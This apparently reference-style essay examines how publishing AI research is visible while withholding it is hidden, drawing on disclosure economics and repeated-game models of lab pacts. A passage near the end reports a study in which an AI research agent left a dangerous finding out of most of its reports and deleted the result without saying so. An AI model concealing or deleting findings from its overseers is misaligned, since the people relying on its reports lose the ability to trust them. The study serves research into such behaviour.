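# Asymmetric observability of publishing versus withholding AI research

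## What outsiders can see when research is published, withheld or never done

Artificial intelligence has mostly been an open field. Researchers post papers online, often with the code, and competitors can read them the same day. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, credits this to early figures in machine learning, who set out to make openness the norm so that others could check each advance and build on it. But laboratories also withhold some results, and outsiders usually can't tell whether a laboratory has withheld a result, searched and failed to find one, or never searched. The observability asymmetry is this difference between publishing, which everyone can see, and withholding, which outsiders usually can't. It matters for any agreement about research in which one side's conduct depends on what it believes the other side is doing.

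### Terms

Publishing a result means making it available to anyone, in enough detail for a competent reader to use it. Withholding means having a result and not making it public, whether for safety, for advantage or on official instruction. Many decisions fall between the two.

Partnership on AI, an organisation that coordinates discussion among AI companies, researchers and other groups, distinguishes several ways a laboratory can delay publication. In a timed release, the researchers announce a date in advance. In a staged release, they put out weaker versions first and watch how people use them. In an "evented" release, they hold the work until something outside happens, such as another group coming close to publishing the same thing, which assumes they can tell how close that group is. To outsiders, an unannounced delay looks like withholding for as long as it lasts.

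A laboratory can also release only part of its work, since the insight, data, code and trained model can be shared separately. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how public posts end up as citations in AI search tools, reports its measurements but leaves out the content-generation templates that would make manipulation easier. Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure: full public release, public release with the dangerous details redacted, access for vetted outsiders only, and delayed release, where the researchers immediately say that they are withholding something and why.

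Withholding a result is different from keeping a model in-house. An unreleased model is an AI system that a developer uses or tests internally and has not offered to the public, but its results may be public. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have internal models far more powerful than anything they sell. Yet an Anthropic mathematician had already used one of these models to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A company can also sell access to a model for years and never publish how it trained it.

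Outsiders do not know that a secret project exists, whereas a withheld result can be well publicised. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that AI companies had told the government of discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Three days later Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that a British official told journalists the discovery was new and valid but declined to identify the algorithms. The public therefore knows that the result exists and which companies have it, but does not know its content.

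### Why researchers considered holding back

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs, but released only a small version (117 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training) for fear that people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. In May it released a larger version and offered the two largest to partners working on countermeasures. Some observers approved, while others accused the company of fear-mongering or suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their copy to show that withholding it was futile. Connor Leahy, working independently, also replicated the largest version but decided not to release it, to help establish a norm of restraint. Outsiders know about that decision only because Leahy disclosed it.

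Crootof, writing that October, found no agreement on AI researchers' duties to the public when deciding whether to publish, and called for shared norms before the next case. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked when publishing helps attackers more than defenders. Publishing a software flaw often favours defence, because the vendor can write a patch within weeks and send it to everyone. AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which nobody can change quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases. Partnership on AI later published a white paper with six recommendations for researchers, research managers, and conferences and journals. All these proposals were voluntary, as is *Principles for Responsible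 AI Consciousness Research* (2025), which asks any team that believes it has built a conscious system not to publish the full technical details, in case others copy the system and mistreat it.

The other motive concerns rivals, and can be public-spirited or commercial. Anthropic gives a public-spirited reason in *Core Views on AI Safety*. It generally does not publish research that makes AI systems more capable, because it does not want to speed up progress. As an example of the commercial motive, Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The account comes from the Financial Times, which spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

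### Four agreements, seen from outside

Laboratories or governments that want to go beyond voluntary norms can make different kinds of agreement, and the asymmetry affects each kind differently. In the table, an outsider is anyone outside the laboratory in question, including the other parties to the agreement. Defection means breaking a pact while the other side keeps it, except in the last row, where it means failing to carry out the duty.

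| Agreement | What compliance looks like | What defection looks like | Which of the two an outsider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pact to withhold: the parties do not publish certain results | Silence, whether or not a party has found anything | A paper, a code release or some other publication | Defection |
| Pact to share: the parties disclose certain results to one another | A disclosure reaches the other parties, or there is nothing to disclose | Silence, or a disclosure with something missing | Compliance, where there is a disclosure; the other parties see what arrives but cannot tell whether it is everything |
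| Pact to abstain: the parties do not do certain research at all | No work, and so nothing to show | Secret work | Normally neither |
| Duty to report privately to a government or auditor | A confidential report, or nothing to report | No report, or an incomplete one | The recipient sees the reports that arrive; rivals and the public see neither |

In a hypothetical case, two rival labs, A and B, may each find a cheap training method that makes a model far better at breaking into computer networks. Neither knows whether the other has found it.

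Suppose A and B have a pact to withhold. A finds the method in March and keeps quiet. B sees that A has published nothing of the kind, which is all the pact requires. If A posts a paper in June, B knows by that evening, without needing an inspector. If A leaked the method anonymously, B would see that somebody had published it but not who. In either case, B can't undo the publication. Crootof makes the general point that researchers can always release something later but can never recall it. B is almost certain to detect publication, but by then the damage is done, so the pact has to work by deterring A beforehand.

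Suppose labs A and B agree to share a method as soon as either has it, perhaps so that both can prepare defences. B can see when A sends the method, but if A sends nothing, B sees exactly what it would see if A had found nothing. A can also send most of the method and leave out the one setting that makes it work. Even many honest disclosures would not prove that A has sent everything.

Under a pact to abstain, neither lab may look for the method. Lab A has nothing to show if it obeys, and if it cheats with a small team, it will try to look the same. A cheating lab also has a reason not to publish the method, since doing so would reveal that it had searched. A similar arrangement exists at the time of writing, though it follows official instruction rather than a pact between equals. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, relays a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic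 have paused their AI work on cryptography while the NSA considers requiring security clearances and a first look at findings. Newspaper readers cannot check whether the pause is complete.

Finally, A may have a duty to report the method to a government office or an auditor but not to B. B can't see the report, so it has to trust the auditor to say whether A is complying, and the auditor may say nothing. If A finds the method and doesn't report it, neither B nor the auditor knows. In the cryptography case, the companies did report, and the public learned of it because the government chose to announce it.

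### What a visible breach leaves hidden

As the first row shows, a breach is easiest to catch when the pact is to withhold research, which matters a good deal for enforcement. Such a pact is difficult in other ways.

Restraint earns A no credit, because B can confirm that A has not published but not that A ever had anything to withhold. A lab that has withheld a dangerous method for two years, at real sacrifice, has the same public record as a lab that never found it, so B learns little about how A would behave when restraint requires sacrifice. Restraint also hurts individual researchers. The problems Partnership on AI foresaw include a researcher who gets no recognition for a discovery because there is no way to register it without publishing, and a talented newcomer who picks an employer with no review process because publishing everything is better for a career.

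A lab can announce that it is withholding something, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but the announcement can itself reveal too much. Partnership on AI warns that the mere news that a new capability is within reach can be dangerous. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes an example from the December 2026 case. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely respected cryptography library, looked at which algorithms the NSA's guidance flagged and inferred that the hidden finding may be an attack by ordinary computers on widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. If his guess is right, the announcement revealed the target of the attack, though not the method. Navaie's proposal tries to limit what announcements reveal with a public log that records only the categories of material withheld, the level of disclosure, a date for reconsidering and the names of the people who decided. Labs that use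 the log get credit for it, but the log cannot expose a lab that leaves out a finding, because a lab that found nothing would also have an empty log.

A pact to withhold forbids A to publish the method, but unless the parties agree to further limits, A may still use it to train its own models. Anthropic is open about following this pattern. It does capabilities research, builds its models on it, and generally does not publish it. Mills reports a debate inside and around the leading companies over whether to stop releasing the strongest models and reserve them for internal use, which would extend the pattern from methods to whole systems. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Both Crootof and Partnership on AI saw early on that a company could present the protection of its intellectual property as responsibility. Crootof's remedy is for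 a lab to explain what its system can do and why it is holding back, so that others can criticise weak reasons. That is a decent remedy when people know a lab is withholding something, but it doesn't help with the method A found in March, which outsiders don't know about.

When a lab publishes less, the rest of its work also becomes harder to see. Shevlane and Dafoe, although sympathetic to restraint, point out that openness gives outsiders some view of the projects inside laboratories, and that outsiders need that view to hold laboratories to account. If A and B spend years honoring a broad pact to withhold, each has fewer of the other's papers to read, and so fewer chances to notice that the other is working on something it promised to leave alone. Keeping a pact to withhold can therefore weaken a pact to share or to abstain between the same two labs.

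A third lab, C, which never signed the agreement, may already be using the method secretly. If so, the restraint of A and B achieves less than they think, and they cannot tell how much less. In the model of AI release in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), withholding a system delays only those who have no other route to a comparable one, whether by developing it, stealing it or getting it from a competitor. The model's baseline assumes that a sophisticated adversary takes 1.05 years on average to obtain an adequate substitute, and an ordinary defender 1.43. After two years, the adversary has roughly an 85 per cent chance of having one and the defender about 75 per cent. Commey does not conclude that release is better, since it also gives the capability to opportunists who had no other route to it. But anyone deciding whether to withhold would want to know the real rates, which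 depend in large part on the secret work of non-members.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a researcher who expects another group to publish the same thing soon should set that part of the worry aside and ask what the whole field should do. This is sensible advice when the other group will publish, but it does not help with rivals who have no intention of publishing. The two companies that found cryptographic weaknesses in 2026 said the weaknesses had always existed. Soghoian asks whether the NSA, which claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, had found them first, but only people with access to classified information can answer that.

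## What can be inferred from silence

Suppose lab B has waited a year and seen nothing from lab A about the cheap training method. B can think of five explanations. A may never have looked for the method, or may have looked and not found it. If A did find it, A may still be writing it up, or may be keeping it back because it is dangerous or because it is useful. B would see the same silence in all five cases.

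None of the five is far-fetched. John Ioannidis, who studies research practice at Stanford University, led a search for papers from 317 private AI companies valued at over $1 billion. More than half had never led a paper or preprint, according to *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026). Some of those companies presumably do no research worth publishing. Others announce their work in blog posts, which Ioannidis did not count. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, which hosts open models, pointed out that peer review can take months or years, far too slow for a start-up. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas said that a drug company can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent, whereas an AI company gains little commercially by disclosing a technical advance. Google published the architecture behind today's language models in 2017 and patented parts of it, but another researcher, Mohamed Abdalla,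 said that nobody pays Google for it.

Commercial secrecy can extend to what other people write. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over evaluators' publications because they worried about trade secrets. On the safety side, more than two dozen sources told Mills that the gap between AI's power and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. They worried about releasing models rather than publishing methods, but a manager who shares their worry has a reason to keep quiet about both. A's managers can honestly believe that a method is dangerous and also enjoy being the only people who have it, in which case even A's own staff might struggle to say which motive explains the silence.

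### When silence counts as bad news

Economists worked out in the early 1980s when a buyer can infer what a silent seller is withholding. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know the seller knows the exact number. The seller may label the box, say something vague such as "at least three apples", or say nothing, but may not lie. Labelling costs nothing, and anyone can check a label for free after the sale.

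Suppose buyers assume an unlabelled box is average and pay for 50 apples. Sellers with more than 50 then lose money by staying silent, so they label their boxes. The boxes left unlabelled hold 50 or fewer and average 25. Once buyers notice this, they pay for only 25, which gives sellers with more than 25 a reason to label theirs too. The average falls to about 12, then to 6, and so on until an unlabelled box is worth nothing. Economists call this unravelling. Grossman's argument is shorter. If the box held even three apples, the seller could have said "at least three", so buyers can infer from silence that it holds none. By the same reasoning, they can take "at least six" to mean exactly six.

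Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who has several facts about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. In equilibrium the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman omits is as unfavourable as possible, so the salesman does best to disclose everything that matters. Milgrom acknowledged that this requires the buyer to be able to check both the facts and a statement like "I have reported everything I know." He suggested that a model could instead treat the number of facts as random and unverifiable, but did not pursue the idea.

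In some parts of AI, silence does suggest bad news. If a company launches a model without reporting its score on a test that every competitor runs, readers reasonably suspect a poor score, because they know the company could have run the test in an afternoon and published the score for free.

### When there may be nothing to disclose

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. One of Dye's answers is that investors can't be sure the manager has a forecast. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this point. When a manager says nothing, investors can't tell whether the manager has no information or bad news, so some managers with bad news can withhold it.

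Suppose half of all apple sellers received their boxes sealed and can't label them because they don't know how many apples are inside. Their boxes average 50 apples, so the price of an unlabelled box doesn't fall to zero but settles at the price of about 41 apples. A seller who knows that the box holds 60 will label it, and one who knows that it holds 30 will stay quiet and get the price of 41. If only one seller in ten doesn't know the count, the price still settles at that of about 24 apples. A small number of sellers who don't know their count can therefore make it possible for many others to hide a low one.

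Dye (2015), in *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, gives the general formula. Let p be the probability that the seller has information, and G the share of informed sellers whose news is bad enough to withhold. The probability that a silent seller knows nothing is then

(1 − p) / (1 − p + pG)

With p at one half and G at 0.41, about 71 per cent of silent sellers are honest. The other 29 per cent rely on being mistaken for them.

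Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic (2020), in *How often do managers withhold information?*, estimated from annual earnings forecasts that company managers faced some obstacle to disclosure 35 per cent of the time, and that when they had information they withheld it 17 per cent of the time. If the managers who faced an obstacle had nothing to tell, informed withholders make up 0.65 × 0.17, or about 11 per cent of all cases. Managers are then silent in 35 + 11, or 46 per cent of cases, and dividing 11 by 46 gives 24 per cent, which matches the paper's estimate of how often a silent manager has information. These estimates were possible because companies forecast earnings every year and later report the actual earnings, whereas nobody later publishes an audited list of the methods that an AI laboratory withheld.

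People also tend to interpret silence too favourably. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of the missing information unless they had repeated feedback. A lab watching a rival gets almost no such feedback.

Unravelling can also stop because disclosure is costly. In *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), the cost has to outweigh what the sender gains by disclosing. In *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), any cost at all rules out full disclosure. The sender's secret in that model is how old its information is, and one very stale observation is worth hardly more than another, so nobody with very stale information would pay to certify its age. The difference hardly matters for a valuable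 AI method, since publishing it gives it to every competitor, which is a large cost in either model.

### How well AI research fits

AI research looks much more like Dye's case than Grossman's. B doesn't know whether A has the method, or even whether there is a method to find. A can't prove that it found nothing, and it loses a lot by disclosing something it did find.

The models' assumptions about motive fit AI labs less well. Grossman's monopolist, Milgrom's salesman and Dye's manager all want to look as good as they can. A lab often wants that too, especially when it is raising money. But it may prefer to look weak, so that rivals don't speed up, governments don't intervene and spies go elsewhere. Or it may want to look restrained because it has promised not to pursue a line of research. A lab with either aim hides its successes, and it has more reason to hide the bigger ones.

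B should not infer from A's silence that A has something. That inference reverses the sceptical argument by assuming that if A had nothing, it would gladly prove it. If a lab with nothing could prove it, silence would unravel as it does in the apple market, but from the other end. It can't, so labs with nothing stay as silent as labs with a great deal.

A lab that wants to look restrained may also bluff by announcing that it is withholding a method it doesn't have. Grossman could leave lies out of the model because a buyer can check a seller's claim by counting the apples, but B can't check A's claim about a method that A doesn't show.

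Grossman also assumed that the buyer and seller would never deal with each other again, to make the strongest case for concealment. Labs watch each other for years, which should make silence easier to interpret, but it also lets A choose when to disclose. In *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026), a sender whose evidence carries no date sometimes withholds even good evidence, although disclosing it would immediately raise the receiver's opinion. A paper's posting date doesn't show when A found the result, so A may be withholding a strong result even if it wants to impress people.

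Penalties for concealment can backfire. In Dye's model, an investigator catches some of the sellers who withhold information and makes them compensate the buyer. Over a wide range of assumptions, higher damages lead the seller to disclose less often. Buyers who expect compensation will pay more when the seller discloses nothing, which makes silence more profitable. This happens because the damages go to the buyer, so a pact that expelled violators, or fined them and gave the money to someone else, might avoid the problem.

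### Putting numbers on it

Suppose that before checking what A has published, B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A has found the method. Counting is the easiest way to follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Out of 100 labs in A's position, 30 would have the method and the other 70 wouldn't, so those 70 would have nothing to publish.

Suppose 30 of 100 labs find such a method. If labs that find it publish 90 per cent of the time, 27 publish and three stay silent. The chance that a silent lab has the method is then 3/73, or about 4 per cent, so B can be a little less concerned. If they publish only 20 per cent of the time, six publish and 24 stay silent, and the chance is 24/94, or about 26 per cent. That is close to the 30 per cent B started with, so B has learned almost nothing from a year of silence.

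| Share of finders that publish | Silent labs that have the method | All silent labs | Chance that a silent lab has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 73 | 4% |
| 50% | 15 | 85 | 18% |
| 20% | 24 | 94 | 26% |
| 0% | 30 | 100 | 30% |

For a prior chance h and a publication rate r, the last column is h(1 − r) / (1 − hr).

Slow write-ups lower the effective publication rate too. If 90 per cent of finders will eventually publish but only half of those papers have come out so far, the effective rate is 45 per cent, and B's estimate falls only to about 19 per cent. B also cannot infer motive from silence. Finders who withhold for safety and finders who withhold for advantage are equally silent, so B's estimate of the balance between them should not change.

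B also needs to estimate A's publication rate, and A's silence is weak evidence about that too. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to be a lab that publishes 90 per cent of such findings or one that publishes 20 per cent. A year of silence about this one method raises B's estimate of the chance that A is the more secretive lab from 50 per cent to only 56 per cent.

This is awkward for anyone who wants labs to withhold dangerous results. As labs adopt a norm of withholding them, the publication rate falls towards zero and B's estimate stays at 30 per cent however long B waits. Others then lose the evidence they could have used to judge whether labs comply with anything beyond the ban on publishing.

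Silence is more informative when a norm of withholding is new, because outsiders can compare it with a group's earlier, steady publication on the subject. In 1942, for example, a Soviet physicist noticed that fission papers had disappeared from Western journals. Outsiders can sometimes count the missing papers. They can't make this comparison in a field that was never open.

A later disclosure can also reveal earlier withholding. Kwon and Jung describe investors who learn bad news about a firm from another source, after which the manager discloses information showing that things are not so bad. Investors can then tell that the manager had been withholding it. Similarly, if B published a crude version of the method and A replied two days later with a polished one and a year of test results, B would know that A had been working on the method all year without publishing it.

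A party also behaves differently when outsiders are likely to know whether it has information. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* finds that a firm withholds less when investors are more likely to know whether it has received information. This result applies to a firm that wants a high share price. A lab that wants to look weak would instead have reason to spend more on secrecy.

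### Proving that one has nothing

A lab that has a result can usually prove it by publishing the result or demonstrating it. For instance, someone who claims to have a fast way of factoring large numbers can factor one that a doubter picks. Repeated failures wouldn't prove that the person lacks the method, since they could be failing on purpose.

A could open its records, but B would want to know whether they were complete. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives a similar example from finance. A trader builds up a record during an incubation period whose length investors don't know, so the trader can leave out some poor returns and present the shorter record as complete. An honest trader can't prove that nothing is missing. Similarly, B could check every notebook page A handed over and still not know whether A had withheld others.

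*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a proposal that gives an idea of how much access B would need. The AI Futures Project proposed an arms control deal between the United States and China under which, roughly, everyone could see anything that any AI researcher could see, including training code and model designs, and could run any experiment that any researcher could run. With that access, B could search A's systems for the method and treat a failure to find it as decent evidence that A does not have it. Two commercial rivals would have to give up nearly all their trade secrets to allow such a search. B would still miss a project on undisclosed computers, or an idea that one scientist had worked out and told nobody about.

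A might not know what it has found, either. In *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) gave several AI models the role of an autonomous research agent that had made and verified a discovery, such as fast factoring, which would break much of today's encryption. The agent had to report its progress to an organisation, and the prompt mentioned that these reports often leaked to the military. GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, left the dangerous finding out of 93 per cent of its reports. In 57 per cent of the runs it deleted the result and did not report the finding. Three other models rarely deleted a finding, and always reported the deletion when they did. The researchers made up the scenario, so the percentages may not carry over to real laboratories. But if A handed its research to an agent that behaved this way, A's director could mistakenly tell B, in good faith, that the lab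 had found nothing.

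## Why reciprocity depends on detecting defection

Lab B cannot confirm that lab A has found nothing, but B must still keep deciding whether to comply with their pact. Rival governments have no court to enforce their agreements, and labs may not want to explain theirs to a judge, so each side's main protection is that it can stop complying if the other stops. Reciprocity means keeping a pact for as long as one believes the other side is keeping it, so each side needs some way to detect a breach.

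Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If they play once, both defect. If they play repeatedly, a player who defects can lose the other's cooperation from then on, and that threat may keep both cooperating. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development has the structure of this dilemma when certain payoff conditions hold. Dasdan also gives an exact condition, with computer-checked proofs, under which such a threat sustains cooperation, but leaves open the problem of false alarms, where a player is wrongly thought to have defected.

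### A pact whose breach is secret

Suppose A and B have promised not to look for the cheap training method. In each round, each lab either keeps the promise or secretly works on the method. The model needs six symbols:

- T is what a lone defector gets in a round (5).
- R is what each side gets when both keep the pact (3).
- P is what each side gets when both defect (1).
- S is what the deceived side gets (0).
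- δ, the discount factor, is how much a point in the next round is worth now (0.9). It also covers the chance that there is no next round, for instance because A goes out of business.
- d, the detection probability, is the chance that B notices a breach in the round when it happens.

Once B notices a breach, the pact ends and both sides defect from then on. The example assumes that B does not notice its losses before then, because a payoff of 0 where it expected 3 would reveal the breach at once.

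If both sides keep the pact forever, each gets 3 per round. Each round is discounted by a factor of δ relative to the one before, so each side's total is R/(1 − δ), or 30.

If A cheats for one round, it gets 5 where it would have got 3, a gain of T − R = 2. With probability d, B notices, and from the next round on A gets 1 a round where it would have got 3. Over all later rounds that loss adds up to δ(R − P)/(1 − δ), or 18. A therefore gains 2 for certain and has a chance d of losing 18. Cheating stops paying once 18d reaches 2, so the minimum detection probability is

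d = (1 − δ)(T − R) / (δ(R − P))

or about 11 per cent. The same threshold applies to a lab that means to cheat in every round until someone notices, because after each undetected round it faces the same choice again. S does not appear in the formula, since B's loss makes no difference to A's temptation.

An 11 per cent chance of detection per round is a low threshold. If a round lasts three months, B could miss a year-long secret project more than 60 per cent of the time and still deter A from starting it. But the threshold rises quickly with the prize. If a lone defector gets 20 a round, it is about 94 per cent, and if the prize is above 21, even certain detection doesn't deter A. The threshold also rises with impatience. With the original prize of 5, it is 25 per cent at a discount factor of 0.8 and 100 per cent at 0.5.

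A prize of 20 might stand for a lead that the other side can't make up. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares AI agreements by how much the first defector would gain. If countries only verify each other's conduct, either can defect suddenly, but the other can respond by abandoning the agreement immediately. If the chips themselves enforce the rules, a country that has secretly learned to bypass them may build a lead while the other is still trying to unlock its own chips.

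The reward for defecting can also grow while the pact is in force. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that pause AI development while their stocks of computing power keep growing. The longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that secretly resumes work can reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months two years in. Its rival would have less time to respond, so deterrence requires more spending on monitoring. Cooperation remains possible only while that monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperating, which is 18.9 months in the example. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out the pact from the start. Gan assumed the national payoffs and took many other inputs from a scenario, so the exact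 figures mean little. The mechanism is plausible, though, so a pact may need better monitoring by its third year than it did in its first.

The detection probability, d, is easy to overestimate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a rational cheat picks the route where inspectors are least likely to catch it, so d for the whole system is roughly that of its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of forbidden work at declared data centres and 5 per cent at undeclared ones, d is about 5 per cent, which is too low to deter cheating even for the smaller prize.

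### False alarms

A lab will sometimes see signs of a breach that never happened. If this happens in 5 per cent of rounds and the first alarm ends the pact for good, a pact between two honest labs will last 20 rounds on average.

Let f be the chance of a false alarm in a round and V the value of the pact to each side. V consists of this round's payoff plus the discounted value of the next round, when the pact has either survived or given way to permanent mutual defection:

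V = R + δ[(1 − f)V + fP/(1 − δ)]

With f at 0.05, V is about 23.8, compared with 30 when there are no false alarms. Each side loses about a fifth of the pact's value although neither has done anything wrong.

False alarms also make cheating more tempting. A has less to lose because the pact might collapse anyway, and A can now be punished even when it is honest. To deter cheating, B now has to raise the alarm in about 21 per cent of the rounds in which A cheats, up from 11 per cent.

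### What forgiveness costs

The obvious remedy is to make the punishment temporary, so that after an alarm both sides defect for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the pact. With false alarms still at 5 per cent, the table shows how often B must raise the alarm for the pact to hold, in rounds when A cheats.

| Punishment after an alarm | Value of the pact to each side | Detection probability needed |
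|---|---|---|
| 2 rounds | 28.4 | 68% |
| 5 rounds | 26.9 | 37% |
| 10 rounds | 25.5 | 27% |
| For good | 23.8 | 21% |

Shorter punishments do less damage after a false alarm, but they also deter cheating less, so B has to catch more breaches. A one-round punishment is too short to deter A even if B catches every breach. Shorter punishments are therefore mainly an option for parties that already monitor each other well.

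B could instead ask for confirmation. Suppose it has two independent sources, each with a 5 per cent rate of false alarms, and ends the pact only if both report a breach in the same round. False alarms then end the pact once in 400 rounds on average, and the pact's value recovers to about 29.6. But each source has to catch a breach about 34 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for a single source. Requiring a second report doesn't help B if both sources are repeating the same rumour.

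### Secret discounts and price wars

Companies that fix prices have the same problem. Each member of a cartel can earn more by secretly offering discounts. Stigler (1964) argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* that enforcing the agreement is basically a matter of detecting these discounts. Once the other members know about a discount, they match it, and it is no longer profitable.

In Stigler's model, if a rival has probability p of hearing about any one customer's discount, and n customers get discounts, the rival hears of at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Even if p is only 1 per cent, this probability is 63 per cent for 100 customers and 99.996 per cent for 1,000. Cartels should therefore be more stable when they sell to many small buyers than when they sell to a few large ones. By the same arithmetic, rivals get thousands of chances to notice something when a lab breaks a pact to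 share and builds the undisclosed method into a product with thousands of customers, but far fewer when a lab breaks a pact to abstain and keeps the results for its own use.

Cartel members can notice customers leaving even if they don't hear of a discount. Stigler calculated how much business a cheat could take before its rivals stopped attributing the loss to chance. With ten sellers, 100 buyers and a 90 per cent chance that a buyer stays with its usual supplier, a cheat could increase its sales by about 50 per cent by taking a little from each rival. If the other nine pooled their figures, the limit fell to about 29 per cent. But Stigler noted that the cheat may be one of the firms supplying figures.

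The model above left out evidence such as lost business, and labs do have some of it. B can see that it is losing contracts to A, but it will struggle to tell whether A has a secret method, more chips or better salespeople. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a dice game in which a player expects to lose 15 of 50 rounds and loses 20. That could be bad luck, but after 400 losses in 1,000 rounds the player would conclude that the die was unfair. B could monitor A in the same way if it had 1,000 rounds, but a single undisclosed breakthrough might settle the competition long before then.

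Stigler also explained that a cartel that detects cheating slowly or incompletely sets its price only a little above the competitive one, so that members have little reason to cheat. In the model above, a detection probability of 5 per cent would support a pact only if the lone defector's prize were 3.9 or less. Two labs that can't watch each other closely could still agree to leave alone research that neither wants very much. Even that may be hard to negotiate, since Stigler gave "directions of research" as an example of a subject where firms lack a clear joint policy to agree on.

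Stigler's cartel punishes firms that cheat, but the cartel described in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) also punishes when nobody has cheated. Its firms agree to restrict output, but each sees only its own output and the market price. A low price may mean that another firm has overproduced or that customers are buying less. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed period, then restrict output again.

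In equilibrium, no firm in this model overproduces. Every firm can work out that its rivals have no reason to, so when the price falls, they all know that weak demand caused it. They start a price war anyway, because overproducing would be profitable if low prices had no consequences. In Green and Porter's example, which uses roughly the figures Porter had estimated for the American rail freight cartel of the 1880s, a price war breaks out about once a year and lasts ten weeks. An observer might mistake each price war for the collapse of the cartel, although the cartel could not survive without them.

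A pact to share could use a similar rule. Discoveries come irregularly, so if A discloses little in a year, it may be withholding results or may have found little. A and B could agree to stop sharing for six months whenever either discloses fewer than a set number of results. Honest labs would sometimes trigger the suspension, and they would have to carry it out even if they believed nobody had cheated. That would be awkward to explain to a board, but making an exception would weaken the pact.

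The rule works much less well for a pact to abstain. The parties have no regular measure, such as a price or a number of disclosures, of how much forbidden research is going on. Suspending the pact would also lead both sides to start doing the research. They could stop after the six months, but they would still know what they had learned.

Later work on the same cartel model suggests that mild punishments have another drawback. *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) showed that some of the best arrangements in the model use only two levels of output. A blog post, *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), quotes Pearce's explanation that punishing more often and less severely generally does worse, because a wider range of signals then sets off punishment, and that range separates good behaviour from bad less well. For labs, this would mean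 ignoring weak evidence and reacting very strongly to strong evidence. That works in the model, but the severest punishment under a pact to abstain is an unrestrained race, and the injured side may not want to start one.

### When each side sees something different

The firms in Green and Porter's model all see the same price, so they all know when a punishment starts and ends. Rival labs rarely have such a shared signal. A and B each have their own analysts and sources, and neither knows what the other has seen, a situation economists call private monitoring.

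Suppose B's analysts wrongly conclude that A is running a forbidden project, and B responds by starting one. A detects B's project but doesn't know about the analysts' report, so as far as A can tell, B cheated first. A retaliates, which B takes as proof that its analysts were right. Each side now believes it is punishing the other, and they have not agreed on a date to stop.

B could also do nothing. If it expects A to be honest, it will assume the report is wrong. A doesn't know that the report exists, so B can ignore it without looking weak. B loses less by doing nothing, but if A can predict this, A no longer has much to fear from cheating. The cartel avoids this problem because a firm that ignored a low price would be restricting its output while all its rivals expanded theirs.

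Private monitoring also affects a pact to share. A may send B a complete description of the training method, and B may still fail to get the method to work. Each knows what it did, but A can't tell how hard B tried and B can't tell whether A left something out, so either could honestly accuse the other.

The two sides can reduce the problem by appointing one inspector who reports to both, or by showing each other their evidence. But states often refuse the access an inspector needs, and if B's evidence reveals how it learned of a project, A can hide the next one better.

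### Why a visible breach is still hard to deter

According to the formula, a pact to withhold should be the easiest to keep. B is almost certain to notice when A publishes, so d is close to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the threat of ending the pact deters A from publishing for any prize up to 21, and such a pact fails for reasons other than undetected publication.

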